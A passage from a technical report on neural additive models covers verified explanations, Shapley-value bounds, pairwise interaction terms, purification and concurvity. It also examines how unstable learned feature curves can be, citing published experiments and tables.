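| First and second | 1 | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| All three | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If class 1 requires a total of at least 3, three of the eight combinations qualify. The reduction in work is much larger for bigger models. With 30 features, ten values per feature, and contributions between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01, there are 10³⁰ combinations but only 30,001 possible totals, and the program needs about nine million additions. One could also use the table to check whether a feature is redundant, because it shows which totals the other features can reach.

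For a NAM, the contributions need to be coarse. Storing the weights with fewer digits does not ensure this, since a network can combine coarse weights into finely graded outputs. Rounding the contributions also changes the model slightly. Rounding to the nearest 0.01 moves each contribution by up to 0.005, so with 30 features the score could move by up to 0.15 and reverse some close decisions.

### Bounding Shapley values for ordinary networks

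For an ordinary network, even the Shapley values of the score are #P-hard to compute. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriSHAP, which uses bound propagation to find guaranteed lower and upper bounds on these values. VeriSHAP bounds whole groups of feature sets at once, so it may not have to examine every set.

Suppose adding income to any set of other features raises the output by between 1 and 3. Income's Shapley value must then lie between 1 and 3. To narrow this range, the program splits the sets into those with and without age, which each carry half the total weight in the Shapley formula. If adding income raises the output by 1 to 1.4 without age and by 2 to 3 with it, the limits become

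0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 2 = 1.5  and  0.5 · 1.4 + 0.5 · 3 = 2.2

The program keeps splitting groups until the limits are close enough or meet. They meet immediately for a linear model, but for other networks the program may eventually have to consider every set separately.

Boetius and colleagues compared VeriSHAP with ExactSHAP, which goes through every set. They used the first ten test cases from each of several datasets and allowed 600 seconds. The times below are medians, and "within 10%" means that the midpoint of the limits is guaranteed to differ from the true value by at most 10% of the network's output.

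| Dataset | Possible sets | ExactSHAP (s) | VeriSHAP, within 10% (s) | VeriSHAP, exact (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 2²⁰ | 9 | 16 | 20 |
| Breast Cancer | 2³⁰ | Failed | 49 | Failed |
| Sonar | 2⁶⁰ | Failed | 13 | Failed |

With 20 features or fewer, going through every set was faster. ExactSHAP ran out of memory on larger problems, while VeriSHAP found exact values with up to 25 features and useful limits with up to 60. But the number of features does not fully determine the difficulty, since VeriSHAP could not find tight limits on three other datasets with fewer than 60 features.

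The program did especially well on an image of a handwritten digit divided into 64 squares. It found the exact values in 34 seconds, even though there are 2⁶⁴ possible sets of squares. The bounds showed that the network's output was the same for many of these sets, so the program could handle them together.

These experiments explain outputs such as class scores. VeriSHAP is unnecessary for a NAM's score, because the NAM's centred contributions already equal the interventional Shapley values. It would be more useful for explaining a NAM's labels, but the experiments do not show how quickly the limits would narrow when the output jumps at a threshold.

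## What happens when features interact

A bicycle rental system is busiest at commuting time on working days and around midday on days off. A NAM cannot represent this pattern, because changing one feature always moves its score by the same amount, whatever the other features are. Suppose these are the average rentals per hour:

| | 8 a.m. | Noon |
|---|---|---|
| Working day | 400 | 200 |
| Day off | 100 | 300 |

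Going from 8 a.m. to noon lowers rentals by 200 on a working day and raises them by 200 on a day off. The closest additive model predicts 300 at both times on a working day and 200 at both times on a day off, so it is wrong by 100 in all four cases. Its curve for the hour is flat, so a reader would conclude that the time of day makes no difference. A term that takes both features as input can correct the errors by adding 100 at 8 a.m. on working days and at noon on days off, and subtracting 100 in the other two cases.

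Two features can appear together in a formula without interacting in this sense. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) gives the example log(x₁²x₃) + x₂x₃. The logarithm splits into the sum 2 log x₁ + log x₃, so x₁ and x₃ don't interact, but x₂ and x₃ do because their product can't be split this way. A NAM used as a classifier can still represent some non-additive rules, because only the sign of its score matters. For example, it can approve only the applicants who have both a home and a guarantor by giving a point for each and subtracting 1.5, but it can't approve only those who have exactly one of the two.

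### Models with pair terms

Lou and colleagues added terms for selected pairs of features to an additive model and called the result a GA²M:

score = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A reader can still inspect each pair term as a heatmap. Choosing the pairs is difficult because 100 features form 4,950 of them. Lou and colleagues first fit the one-feature curves, then freeze them and look for pairs that explain the remaining error. Their ranking method, FAST, cuts the range of each feature in a pair once. This divides the plane into four quadrants, and FAST predicts the average remaining error in each. It tries every position for the cuts and ranks the pair by how much the best combination reduces the squared error.

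On artificial data with 11 interacting pairs and 10,000 cases, FAST put ten of the 11 at the top of its ranking in about ten seconds. The most accurate alternative found all 11 but took almost a week. In a test with 100 features, however, FAST needed about a million cases to rank the pairs well. Correlated features can also produce false pairs, although in one test the weight of a false pair shrank quickly once the model started fitting it.

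EBMs fit their pair terms with boosted trees. *NODE-GAM* (Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg, 2021) instead uses decision trees that can be trained by gradient descent, and it selects the pairs during training. Each tree gradually narrows to at most two features, and gates let it pass its output only to trees that use the same two.

The obvious way to add interactions to a NAM is to include a separate two-input network for every pair of features. On the FICO data, Radenovic and colleagues found that this increased the model from 262,000 parameters to 5.3 million and cut its speed from 123,000 cases per second to 6,000. Sharing basis functions among the pairs kept the model at about 300,000 parameters.

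There are too many larger combinations to try one by one, since 30 features have more than a billion subsets. In *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, Enouen and Liu (2022) use a partly trained ordinary network to find combinations that are likely to matter. They also assume heredity, meaning that a large combination is worth considering only if smaller ones inside it look important.

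### How much accuracy pair terms add

Chang and colleagues compared EBMs with and without pair terms. The table shows some of their results next to those for XGBoost, which allows interactions of any size.

| Dataset (measure) | EBM, single features | EBM with pairs | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals (RMSE, lower is better) | 100.0 | 50.1 | 49.2 |
| Wine quality (RMSE, lower is better) | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
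| Higgs particle data (error rate, lower is better) | 0.301 | 0.277 | 0.233 |
| MIMIC-II (AUC, higher is better) | 0.835 | 0.848 | 0.844 |
| Income (AUC, higher is better) | 0.927 | 0.928 | 0.928 |
| Customer churn (AUC, higher is better) | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.847 |

Adding pair terms halved the error on bike rentals, matching XGBoost. NODE-GAM's strongest pair was the hour and whether it was a working day, as in the example above. Pairs added almost nothing on the income and churn datasets. On the Higgs data, they closed only part of the gap, and Chang and colleagues suspect that interactions among three or more features account for the rest.

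Lou and colleagues found the same unevenness across ten datasets. On average, adding pair terms reduced the additive model's error by 16% on numerical outcomes and 19% on classification, making it nearly as accurate as random forests. But error fell by about half on one dataset in each group. Without those two, the average reductions are about 7% and 10%.

Leaving out interactions can also distort the one-feature curves. Zhang and colleagues mention this loss of fidelity in their critique of additive models. In the bike data, three models without pair terms predicted more rentals as the temperature fell below about 11°C. NODE-GAM with pair terms did not, which Chang and colleagues consider more plausible.

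Interactions make the model harder to read. *Neural Additive Experts* points out that they can obscure what each feature contributes. A model with 11 features has 11 curves but 55 possible heatmaps, one for each pair of features, and finding how much income contributes to one person's prediction means consulting every heatmap that includes income.

### Main effects and pair terms can trade content

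Pair terms also bring back an ambiguity that centring had removed. Suppose a model adds one point for anyone who owns a home, has a guarantor, or both. The table shows three ways to write this rule.

| Version | Intercept | Home: no / yes | Guarantor: no / yes | Pair term: neither / one / both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / −1 |
| C | 0.75 | −0.25 / 0.25 | −0.25 / 0.25 | −0.25 / 0.25 / −0.25 |

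All three versions give the same predictions. In version A, neither feature seems to matter by itself, while in version B, each adds a full point and having both brings a penalty. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar example to show that an "and" term and an "or" term can describe the same model.

They resolve the ambiguity by counting as interaction only the variation that no smaller set of features can explain. This is the functional ANOVA decomposition, and it requires each pair term to average zero along every row and every column of its table. Their algorithm, purification, moves any non-zero averages into simpler terms. Starting from version A, it works as follows:

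1. Without a home, the pair term is 0 or 1, depending on the guarantor, so it averages 0.5. With a home, it averages 1. Move these averages to the home curve, which leaves −0.5 and 0.5 in the first row and zeros in the second.
2. The columns now average −0.25 and 0.25. Move these to the guarantor curve.
3. The home curve, now 0.5 and 1, averages 0.75. Move this to the intercept.

The result is version C. One pass is enough here because all four combinations have equal weight. With unequal weights, correcting the columns can disturb the rows, so the algorithm repeats the steps. Lengerich and colleagues prove that the number of repetitions grows only with the logarithm of the precision required.

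The purified terms depend on how common each combination is. If 90% of applicants own a home and, independently, 90% have a guarantor, owning a home raises the home curve by 0.1 instead of 0.5, because most applicants already have the point from their guarantor. The same model therefore has a much flatter home curve for this population. The algorithm also needs terms made of flat steps, as in tree models, so a developer has to approximate a neural pair term on a grid before purifying it.

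### Why sorting no longer works

Purification does not change any prediction, so it cannot change a minimum explanation either. The harder problem is finding one. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues study this for Any-Order NAMs, a form they take from Kim, Choi and Kim (2022), in *Higher-order Neural Additive Models*:

F(x) = β₀ + Σ f_T(x_T), summed over the sets T in a chosen list

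Each f_T is a neural network that takes only the features in T as input, and the order of the model is the size of the largest T. An ordinary NAM has order 1, and a GA²M made of neural networks has order 2.

The sorting method works only if the free features' drops add up, and they don't once two features share a term. Suppose the intercept is such that the applicant with both a home and a guarantor scores 0.5. Losing either one leaves the score unchanged, so both features have a drop of zero and sorting would free them both. But losing both lowers the score by a point and reverses the decision. The sum of the drops can also be larger than the combined drop, as it was for features 2 and 3 of the toy network.

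A program could compute a separate drop for each pair, but a feature may belong to several pairs, and the value that lowers one term the most may raise another. Refaeli and colleagues state that finding a minimum explanation is Σ₂ᴾ-hard even if each term uses at most a constant number of features. So in the worst case, limiting the size of interactions makes the problem no easier than it is for an ordinary network.

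The printed proof has a gap, because its conditions together allow only a constant number of variables, and such small problems are easy. The theorem is nevertheless true, by a different argument. Imagine a game in which a player answers m yes-or-no questions and an opponent then answers some others. The player wins if at least one rule on a list holds, where each rule specifies three answers. Deciding whether the player can be certain of winning is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. An Any-Order NAM can encode the game:

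- Each of the player's questions has a "yes" feature and a "no" feature, both currently on. Each of the opponent's questions has one feature.
- The intercept is −0.5, and each rule has a term that adds 1 when the rule holds.
- For each of the player's questions, a pair term subtracts a large penalty if both features are off.

An explanation with only m features must include one from each "yes" and "no" pair, since otherwise both features in a pair could switch off. It therefore gives an answer to every question, and it is sufficient exactly when those answers guarantee a win against any opponent.

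Pairs alone are enough to make the problem hard. For numbers x, y and z that are each 0 or 1,

xyz = xy + yz + xz + min over w of w(1 − x − y − z)

where w is also 0 or 1. A three-feature term can therefore become several pair terms and one new feature w. The explanation has no features to spare for w, so w stays free and takes its worst value, as the formula requires.

### Strong sufficiency: a private copy for each term

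Refaeli and colleagues offer two ways around this result. The first is to require a stronger guarantee that is easier to compute. A set of features is strongly sufficient if the prediction holds even when different terms use different values for the same free feature.

The example has three yes-or-no features, an intercept of 0, and two terms, f₁₂ and f₂₃, that share feature 2. The input is (1, 0, 1), and the proposed explanation fixes features 1 and 3.

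| Feature 2 in f₁₂ | Feature 2 in f₂₃ | f₁₂ | f₂₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Only the first two rows describe real inputs, and both give class 1, so features 1 and 3 are sufficient. They are not strongly sufficient, because the third row gives class 0. The cases that strong sufficiency covers always include the real inputs, so every strongly sufficient set is also sufficient.

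With private copies, the terms no longer constrain one another and their drops add up again. Let Δ_T(U) be the most that term T can take off the score when the features in U are free. For class 1, a set S is strongly sufficient exactly when

Σ Δ_T(features of T outside S) ≤ score

In the example, f₁₂ is already at its lowest value, so its drop is 0. The drop of f₂₃ is 5, which is more than the score of 1.

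Strong sufficiency depends on how the model divides its score into terms. Suppose the intercept is 1, a one-feature term contributes 2x, and a pair term contributes −2x. The two terms cancel, so x never affects the prediction. But if x = 1 and each term has a private copy of x, the first term can fall to 0 while the second stays at −2, which makes the score −1. The explanation would then have to include x even though it is irrelevant. Purifying the model first would remove both terms and might shorten other explanations too, but the experiments do not appear to have included this step.

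### The integer program and its stopping rule

A feature can belong to several terms, so freeing it may change several drops at once. Sorting cannot handle this, so Refaeli and colleagues use the mixed-integer linear program described earlier, which marks each feature as fixed or free. For interactions, the program also needs a variable c_T,U for each term T and each subset U of T's features. This variable is 1 if U is exactly the set of free features in T. These variables select one drop per term, and the selected drops must total no more than the score. A one-feature term needs one drop, a pair needs three (either feature free, or both), and a three-feature term needs seven. A model with 20 features and all 190 pairs therefore needs 590 drops.

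The stopping rule is the same as for NAMs. In each round, the solver runs once with the verifier's upper bounds on the drops (the pessimistic run) and once with the lower bounds (the optimistic run). The search stops when both runs return explanations of the same size, because the pessimistic explanation is then the smallest strongly sufficient set.

The number of rounds is at most linear in the model's encoding size, although each round involves NP-hard problems. By default, the program stops after ten rounds. If it reaches that limit, the pessimistic explanation is still valid but may be larger than necessary.

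### Sparse interactions: separate groups

The second approach keeps the ordinary definition of sufficiency but restricts the model. Two features belong to the same group if they share a term or are linked by a chain of features that share terms. For example, if a loan model has pair terms for age and income, for income and debt, and for credit history and recent applications, its groups are {age, income, debt} and {credit history, recent applications}.

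The program adds up the terms inside each group and treats the total as a single function. No feature belongs to two groups, so a feature's private copies can never take different values, and strong sufficiency becomes ordinary sufficiency. The same integer program then finds a true minimum explanation. In the three-feature example, all the features fall into one group. Freeing feature 2 leaves the score at 1 whichever value the feature takes, so its drop is 0 and the program accepts features 1 and 3.

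The amount of computation depends on the size of the largest group. A group of s features needs 2^s − 1 drops, which is 15 for four features and more than a million for 20. Even small terms can form a large group, because a chain of overlapping pairs can connect every feature in the model. A developer therefore has to limit the size of the groups when choosing the interactions.

If the groups share no features, it is also possible to find the smallest change that reverses a prediction. This doesn't work when each group has its own copy of a shared feature, because the change might require that feature to have two values at once.

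### Explanation size and speed

Refaeli and colleagues tested both methods on nine datasets with ε = 0.1, using models with single features and pairs. For strong sufficiency, they trained models with every possible pair. The baselines are the two versions of greedy deletion described earlier, which ran on the same models and checked ordinary sufficiency. Sizes are average percentages of the features, and times are averages in seconds.

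| Dataset | Strong: size | Time | Deletion, lexicographic: size | Time | Deletion, sensitivity: size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 25.7 | 63 | 45.2 | 2,200 | 52.8 | 2,267 |
| Bike Sharing | 33.5 | 61 | 36.3 | 1,137 | 44.5 | 2,666 |
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 | 127 | 3.5 | 3,082 | 2.7 | 3,099 |
| California Housing | 19.7 | 72 | 16.7 | 19 | 16.0 | 18 |
| COMPAS | 50.6 | 26 | 50.3 | 2,805 | 39.9 | 1,806 |
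| Diabetes | 10.2 | 38 | 11.1 | 169 | 9.8 | 142 |
| German Credit | 64.9 | 137 | 77.7 | 3,550 | 73.9 | 3,570 |
| Heart Disease | 29.1 | 131 | 27.1 | 2,766 | 34.2 | 3,369 |
| HELOC | 38.4 | 910 | 72.0 | 3,596 | 77.5 | 3,600 |

Strong sufficiency was the fastest method on every dataset except California Housing, but it gave the smallest explanations on only four of the nine: Adult, Bike Sharing, German Credit and HELOC. On COMPAS, its explanations were about a quarter larger than those from deletion in sensitivity order.

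For the second method, they trained models whose interactions form small groups:

| Dataset | Groups: size | Time | Deletion, lexicographic: size | Time | Deletion, sensitivity: size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 19.5 | 867 | 25.7 | 1,070 | 23.7 | 1,090 |
| Bike Sharing | 23.5 | 243 | 29.1 | 582 | 32.7 | 2,216 |
| Breast Cancer | 1.6 | 46 | 2.4 | 172 | 1.7 | 166 |
| California Housing | 15.7 | 50 | 16.9 | 10 | 15.8 | 10 |
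| COMPAS | 19.7 | 40 | 31.5 | 1,334 | 23.7 | 168 |
| Diabetes | 8.8 | 69 | 11.6 | 79 | 9.7 | 59 |
| German Credit | 31.3 | 216 | 66.3 | 3,064 | 54.8 | 1,620 |
| Heart Disease | 18.9 | 183 | 24.5 | 921 | 24.9 | 1,445 |
| HELOC | 21.1 | 710 | 55.2 | 2,991 | 62.3 | 3,216 |

Here the new method gave the smallest explanations on all nine datasets. A true minimum cannot be larger than the result of deletion on the same input, so the size of the difference is more informative than the number of wins. On HELOC, the average explanation had fewer than 5 of the 22 features, compared with about 12 for the better baseline. On Breast Cancer and California Housing, the average explanation from deletion in sensitivity order was only a few hundredths of a feature larger than the new method's. The paper's text mentions only California Housing as a dataset where deletion was faster, but its figures show that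 deletion in sensitivity order was also faster on Diabetes.

Two aspects of the experiments probably make the new methods look better than they are. First, deletion often ran out of time. On the models with every pair, lexicographic deletion finished only 4 of 200 cases on German Credit, and deletion in sensitivity order finished 11 of 61 on Heart Disease. The average explanation sizes may therefore include unfinished runs or cover different inputs. Second, the main text names α,β-CROWN as the verifier, but the appendix specifies α-CROWN, which tightens linear bounds without branch and bound. On a whole model, those bounds can be too loose to prove that a feature is safe to remove, so deletion keeps it unnecessarily.

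A comparison with a stronger baseline supports this suspicion. On the Adult data, explanations from VeriX+, which tests features in batches, averaged 25.5% of the features, against 25.7% for strong sufficiency. Strong sufficiency therefore lost the large size advantage it had over plain deletion, although VeriX+ finished only 7,562 of the 9,769 cases, compared with 9,665 for strong sufficiency. Strong sufficiency kept more of its speed advantage, with a median time of 18 seconds against 332 for VeriX+.

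### How close strong sufficiency comes to the minimum

Refaeli and colleagues also ran a brute-force search for the smallest ordinary explanation, using the models that include every feature pair. It finished every case on Diabetes and California Housing, the two datasets with eight features. Explanations on Diabetes averaged 0.62 features by brute force and 0.82 under strong sufficiency. On California Housing, the averages were 1.26 and 1.57. The stronger guarantee made explanations about a quarter to a third longer. On datasets with more features, brute force finished only 14 of 61 cases for Heart Disease and none for German Credit.

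Even the exact results need some caution. A second exact method, based on hitting sets, averaged 1.17 features on the same California Housing cases, less than the supposed minimum of 1.26 found by brute force. The two averages cannot both be right. Brute force may have rejected some sufficient sets because the verifier could not prove they were sufficient.

The difference between the two kinds of minimum affects how to read an explanation. In one example, the model predicts no heart disease for a patient. The program returns five features, including chest-pain type and exercise-induced angina, while deletion returns eight. The paper concludes that no explanation has four or fewer features, but the program proved this only for strongly sufficient explanations. The five features do guarantee the prediction, though a shorter ordinary explanation may exist.

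### What the interactions cost

The paper's abstract describes the models with interactions as much more accurate than standard NAMs. The printed comparison is more modest:

| Dataset | NAM: accuracy | Mean features | All pairs: accuracy | Mean features | Small groups: accuracy | Mean features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 86.2% | 1.22 | 88.9% | 1.57 | 87.8% | 1.26 |
| COMPAS | 66.5% | 3.69 | 67.4% | 6.58 | 68.0% | 2.56 |
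| Heart Disease | 85.2% | 2.85 | 85.2% | 3.79 | 85.2% | 2.46 |

On COMPAS, the gains are only 10 and 16 of the 1,056 test cases, so they could be due to chance. Pair terms probably help more on Bike Sharing, given how much they helped in other studies of bike rentals.

Compared with using every pair, restricting the pairs to small groups lowered accuracy on only two of the nine datasets, Bike Sharing and California Housing, by about one percentage point or less. It also gave smaller explanations on all nine. A developer who needs interactions and exact explanations therefore has good reason to do this from the start. However, these explanations take longer to compute than a NAM's. On the three datasets in the table, they averaged between 40 and 183 seconds, compared with between 1 and 6 for a NAM.

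Larger interactions quickly become expensive. On Bike Sharing, Refaeli and colleagues allowed terms with up to two, three and four features, in groups of up to four, five and six:

| Order | Accuracy | Mean features | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.6% | 2.82 | 243 |
| 3 | 91.8% | 2.90 | 914 |
| 4 | 93.0% | 3.37 | 3,501 |

At order 4, only 1,096 of 3,450 cases produced a usable explanation within an hour. The last row covers only those cases, which were probably the easier ones.

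In these experiments, the researchers imposed the small groups themselves. To see whether small groups also arise from data, they used Enouen and Liu's method to detect interactions in ordinary networks trained on Diabetes and Heart Disease, then built Any-Order NAMs with only those interactions. The largest groups had three or four features, and the program found a minimum explanation for every test case. The additive models correctly classified four fewer of the 154 Diabetes cases than the original network, and two fewer of the 61 Heart Disease cases. The datasets have only 8 and 13 features, and data with hundreds of features offer many more chances for overlapping interactions to join into one large group.

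## When the learned curves mislead

Every proof about a NAM takes the trained curves as given, but the training data often only partly determine those curves. Two models can therefore make the same predictions on every recorded case and still differ in their feature contributions and minimum explanations.

Two neural additive models can give the same scores with very different curves, as an example constructed for this report shows. Suppose a bank records each applicant's salary twice, as x₁ from the application form and x₂ from a payslip, and the two figures match for every past applicant. Salaries are scaled so that their average is zero. Both models have an intercept of zero, but model A uses f₁ = x₁ and f₂ = 0, while model B uses f₁ = 6x₁ and f₂ = −5x₂. Whenever the two figures match, both scores equal the scaled salary, so more data of the same kind can't distinguish the models. Centring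 the curves can't distinguish them either, because all the curves already average zero.

In this example, an applicant at (1, 1) has a score of 1, and each figure can vary by up to ε = 0.5. The table adds two more models that fit the data equally well.

| Model | f₁ | f₂ | Drop of x₁ | Drop of x₂ | Minimum explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Empty |
| B | 6x₁ | −5x₂ | 3 | 2.5 | x₁ and x₂ |
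| C | 2.5x₁ | −1.5x₂ | 1.25 | 0.75 | x₁ |
| D | −1.5x₁ | 2.5x₂ | 0.75 | 1.25 | x₂ |

The free features' drops can total at most 1. Model A stays within that limit with both features free, while model B exceeds it if even one is free. All four explanations are provably correct for their own models. The explanations differ because the perturbation region contains inputs such as (0.5, 1.5), where the salaries don't match and the bank has no data. If the region contained only matching salaries, every score would stay at 0.5 or above and all four explanations would be empty. But the sorting method requires features that vary independently, so it can't use such a region.

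### Concurvity and a penalty against it

Exact duplicates are rare, but looser dependence causes the same problem. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define concurvity as the existence of functions of the individual features, not all zero, that sum to zero at every data point. Adding these functions to a fitted model doesn't change its predictions on that data. Concurvity can occur even when the features are uncorrelated. In one of their tests, x₁ is a random number, x₂ is |x₁|, and the outcome equals x₂. The correlation between x₁ and x₂ is zero, but a NAM can learn the function |x₁| and use it in place of x₂. The NAM they trained did something close to this, since the contributions of its two features had a correlation of 0.92.

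Their remedy is a penalty on the average correlation between contributions:

R = [ 2 / (n(n − 1)) ] · Σ over pairs i < j of | corr( fᵢ(xᵢ), fⱼ(xⱼ) ) |

Training minimises the usual loss plus a penalty, λR, with the correlations calculated on each batch. R lies between 0 and 1, and the user chooses λ by plotting error against R. In the test with |z|, the penalty brought the correlation to −0.03 and reduced accuracy only slightly.

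With duplicate features, the concurvity penalty still leads to an arbitrary choice. When Siems and colleagues gave a NAM two identical features, it used both without the penalty and only one with it, and which one depended on the random start. When the two features had a correlation of 0.9, the NAM more often picked the one that determined the outcome. The output penalty described earlier is smallest when the two salary curves each contribute half the salary, which is the arrangement that the concurvity penalty punishes most. Either penalty can make the answer unique, but neither shows which salary figure matters.

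On the California housing data, Siems and colleagues trained 60 NAMs with the penalty and 60 without. The penalty raised the average error from about 0.58 to 0.64, an increase equal to more than a third of NAMs' improvement over linear regression in the original comparison, but it made feature importances vary less between runs. The contributions of households and population largely cancelled each other without the penalty and were small with it. The curve for median income, which is mostly unrelated to the other features, hardly changed. For pairs such as latitude and longitude, the importances fell into two clusters, because the penalty led each model to rely on one correlated feature over the other. Each model became easier to read, but its user still could not be sure that another run would produce a model that relied on the same feature.

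In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang and colleagues object that uncorrelated contributions can still depend on each other, because correlation measures only linear dependence. They trained NAMs on two features with a correlation of 0.9 and a true function of min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂. Penalising correlation more strongly made the contributions less correlated, but a nonlinear dependence remained. The researchers therefore suggest penalising a more general measure of dependence.

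Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026) argue in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* that methods for decorrelating effects, including this penalty, change what the model estimates. The model no longer estimates a feature's whole direct effect, only the part that the other features cannot predict. If education raises income and income helps people repay loans, a decorrelated income effect leaves out the income differences that come from education. It is therefore not the full effect of income, though it may be what a fairness audit needs.

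There is a proven limit on how much concurvity can magnify errors. Split the inputs into two groups and let ρ be the highest correlation that any function of one group can have with any function of the other. The squared error in one group's effect is then at most 1/(1 − ρ²) times the squared error of the predictions, excluding noise. This factor is about 5 when ρ is 0.9 and about 50 when ρ is 0.99, so accurate predictions guarantee accurate curves only when the dependence between the groups is weak. On a small dataset, a network flexible enough to pass through every training point can also imitate another feature's contribution, even when the two features are independent.

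### Equally accurate models with different stories

Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained additive models with nine algorithms on ten datasets. None was a NAM, but the differences they found came from the training methods, which matter for any additive model. The four best algorithms had average AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866, so there was almost no reason to prefer one for its accuracy, yet their curves often disagreed.

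On the COMPAS data, a spline model and a model made of flat steps both showed a clear effect of race on predicted reoffending. A sparse variant of the EBM, which updates the most useful feature at each step, showed almost none. The sparse model was also the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.745 against 0.743 and 0.742 for the other two, so someone who chose it for its accuracy would have concluded that the data contained no racial bias. Chang and colleagues think it had probably absorbed the effect of race through correlated features.

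Sparse models also did worse for some small groups. On COMPAS, the sparse variant's loss was 0.5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall, but 6.5% higher for the 31 Asian defendants. On US income data, its loss was 5% higher overall and 19% higher for 271 people in the racial category "other". Figures for such small groups are noisy, and the sparse variant did slightly better for the 11 Native American defendants. But the effect is plausible, since a training method that favours a few strong features gains little from a feature that matters only to a small group.

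In the intensive-care data, artifacts of the algorithm can look like real findings. The EBM's risk curve for systolic blood pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues point out that doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds, which would lower the risk. The spline model was too smooth to show the dips. But when the researchers generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve, the tree-based models still learned a drop at 175 and an abrupt jump at 225. The treatment explanation may be right, but the EBM's curve is weaker evidence for it than it first appears. Chang and colleagues, who include EBM co-developer Rich Caruana, still recommend tree-based models overall.

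Zhang and colleagues show that the choice of features can be just as uncertain. In an artificial dataset with seven features, the outcome depends directly on features 1, 5 and 6. Feature 5 is the square of feature 3 plus a little noise, so a curve for feature 3 can replace the curve for feature 5 with little loss of accuracy. A NAM with the correct three features had an error of 0.528, compared with 0.539 for one that used feature 3 instead of feature 5. The standard deviation across random seeds was about 0.01, so the two models were barely distinguishable over five runs. The researchers conclude that one stable model may be enough for automating decisions, where predictable behaviour is the main requirement, but not for learning about the data.

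In *The Quadrilateral Loss*, Di Cecco (2026) fitted additive models to the California housing data in four ways: a NAM, backfitting with small networks, one network shared by all the features, and an ensemble of one-split trees. The curves agreed closely where data were plentiful and separated only at the sparse extremes. This seems to conflict with the unstable curves that Siems and colleagues found on the same data, but the choice of features may explain the difference. Siems and colleagues used totals, such as the number of households and bedrooms in a district, which all rise with the district's size. Di Cecco describes averages, such as rooms per household, which remove much of that shared variation. Even so, average rooms and average bedrooms had a correlation above 0.8, and Di Cecco warns that agreement on their curves may reflect the methods' shared preference for smoothness.

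### What the model leaves out

Different methods can agree on a curve that isn't meaningful. Di Cecco's four methods produced similar curves for latitude and longitude, but house prices depend on both coordinates together, and each curve averages over a whole strip of the state. Every additive model has this limitation, so comparing additive models with one another won't reveal it.

Di Cecco's main tool can expose it in an ordinary network trained on the same data. It takes two cases, swaps one feature between them and combines the four predictions so that every additive effect cancels. For the four average rentals in the earlier bicycle example, the test gives

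400 − 200 − 100 + 300 = 400

An additive model always assigns zero to interactions between features. On the housing data, requiring additivity raised the mean squared error by about 35%, and Di Cecco attributes the increase mainly to latitude and longitude. When the data are additive, the curves can be accurate. *Neural Additive Experts* reports that a NAM recovered the true curves from 10,000 simulated cases of this kind.

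Adding pair terms helps only if the data contain combinations of values that distinguish an interaction from single-feature curves. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the interaction x₁x₂ equals the single-feature curve x₁², and no training method can tell them apart. Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026), in *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?*, make this point about an additive model for time series in which some variables modify the effects of others. They argue that the observed range of inputs, more than the network's design, determines whether an interaction can be recovered. A typical sign of an unrecoverable interaction is that it changes from one fit to the next.

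Variables missing from the data distort curves too. For numerical outcomes, Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that if the true model is additive and leaves out a variable z, the best possible fit for x is

learned f(x) = true f(x) + average effect of z among cases with that x

Suppose a drug shortens hospital stays by one day, each step of illness severity lengthens them by three days, and the records don't include severity. If treated patients are on average one step sicker, the drug's curve will show −1 + 3 = 2 extra days. The prediction is right for a typical treated patient, but a hospital that stopped using the drug would lengthen stays. The asthma curve discussed earlier misleads in a similar way, because the model left out the extra care that asthmatics received.

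Pfeuffer and colleagues demonstrated the effect in brain scans from the UK Biobank. They resampled the training data to create an artificial link between age and heavy drinking, then trained a network to detect heavy drinking from the scans. On test data without that link, its AUC was about 0.62, compared with 0.70 for a network trained on data without the link. The first network had apparently used signs of age in the scans. Adding age as a separate term and refitting the last layer recovered most of the loss, provided the two training steps used different cases.

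Even recording every relevant variable would not make a curve causal. If a model of heart disease includes both exercise and blood pressure, the exercise curve leaves out any benefit that comes through lower blood pressure. Someone deciding whether to exercise needs the total effect, which no single curve in that model gives. Pfeuffer and colleagues describe their estimates as purely statistical and say that interpreting them causally requires further assumptions, such as the absence of unmeasured confounding.

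### Random starts and sparse data

A NAM's curves also depend on the random numbers used in training, as the 100 training runs by Radenovic and colleagues showed. The GP-NAM of Zhang and colleagues gives the same curves from any starting point, but they can still be wrong. If two identical features are treated alike, for example, its penalty on large weights would split the effect evenly between them.

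*Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation (2026)* describes the same problem in statistical studies that use machine learning. A researcher who dislikes one result could rerun the analysis with a new seed, which the paper treats as a form of p-hacking. Earlier work advised averaging over enough seeds but didn't establish how many are enough. The paper defines stability by the probability that two seeds give predictions further apart than a chosen threshold. Developers of a NAM would have to apply such a test to the curves as well, because Models A and B make identical predictions for past applicants and so pass any test based on those predictions.

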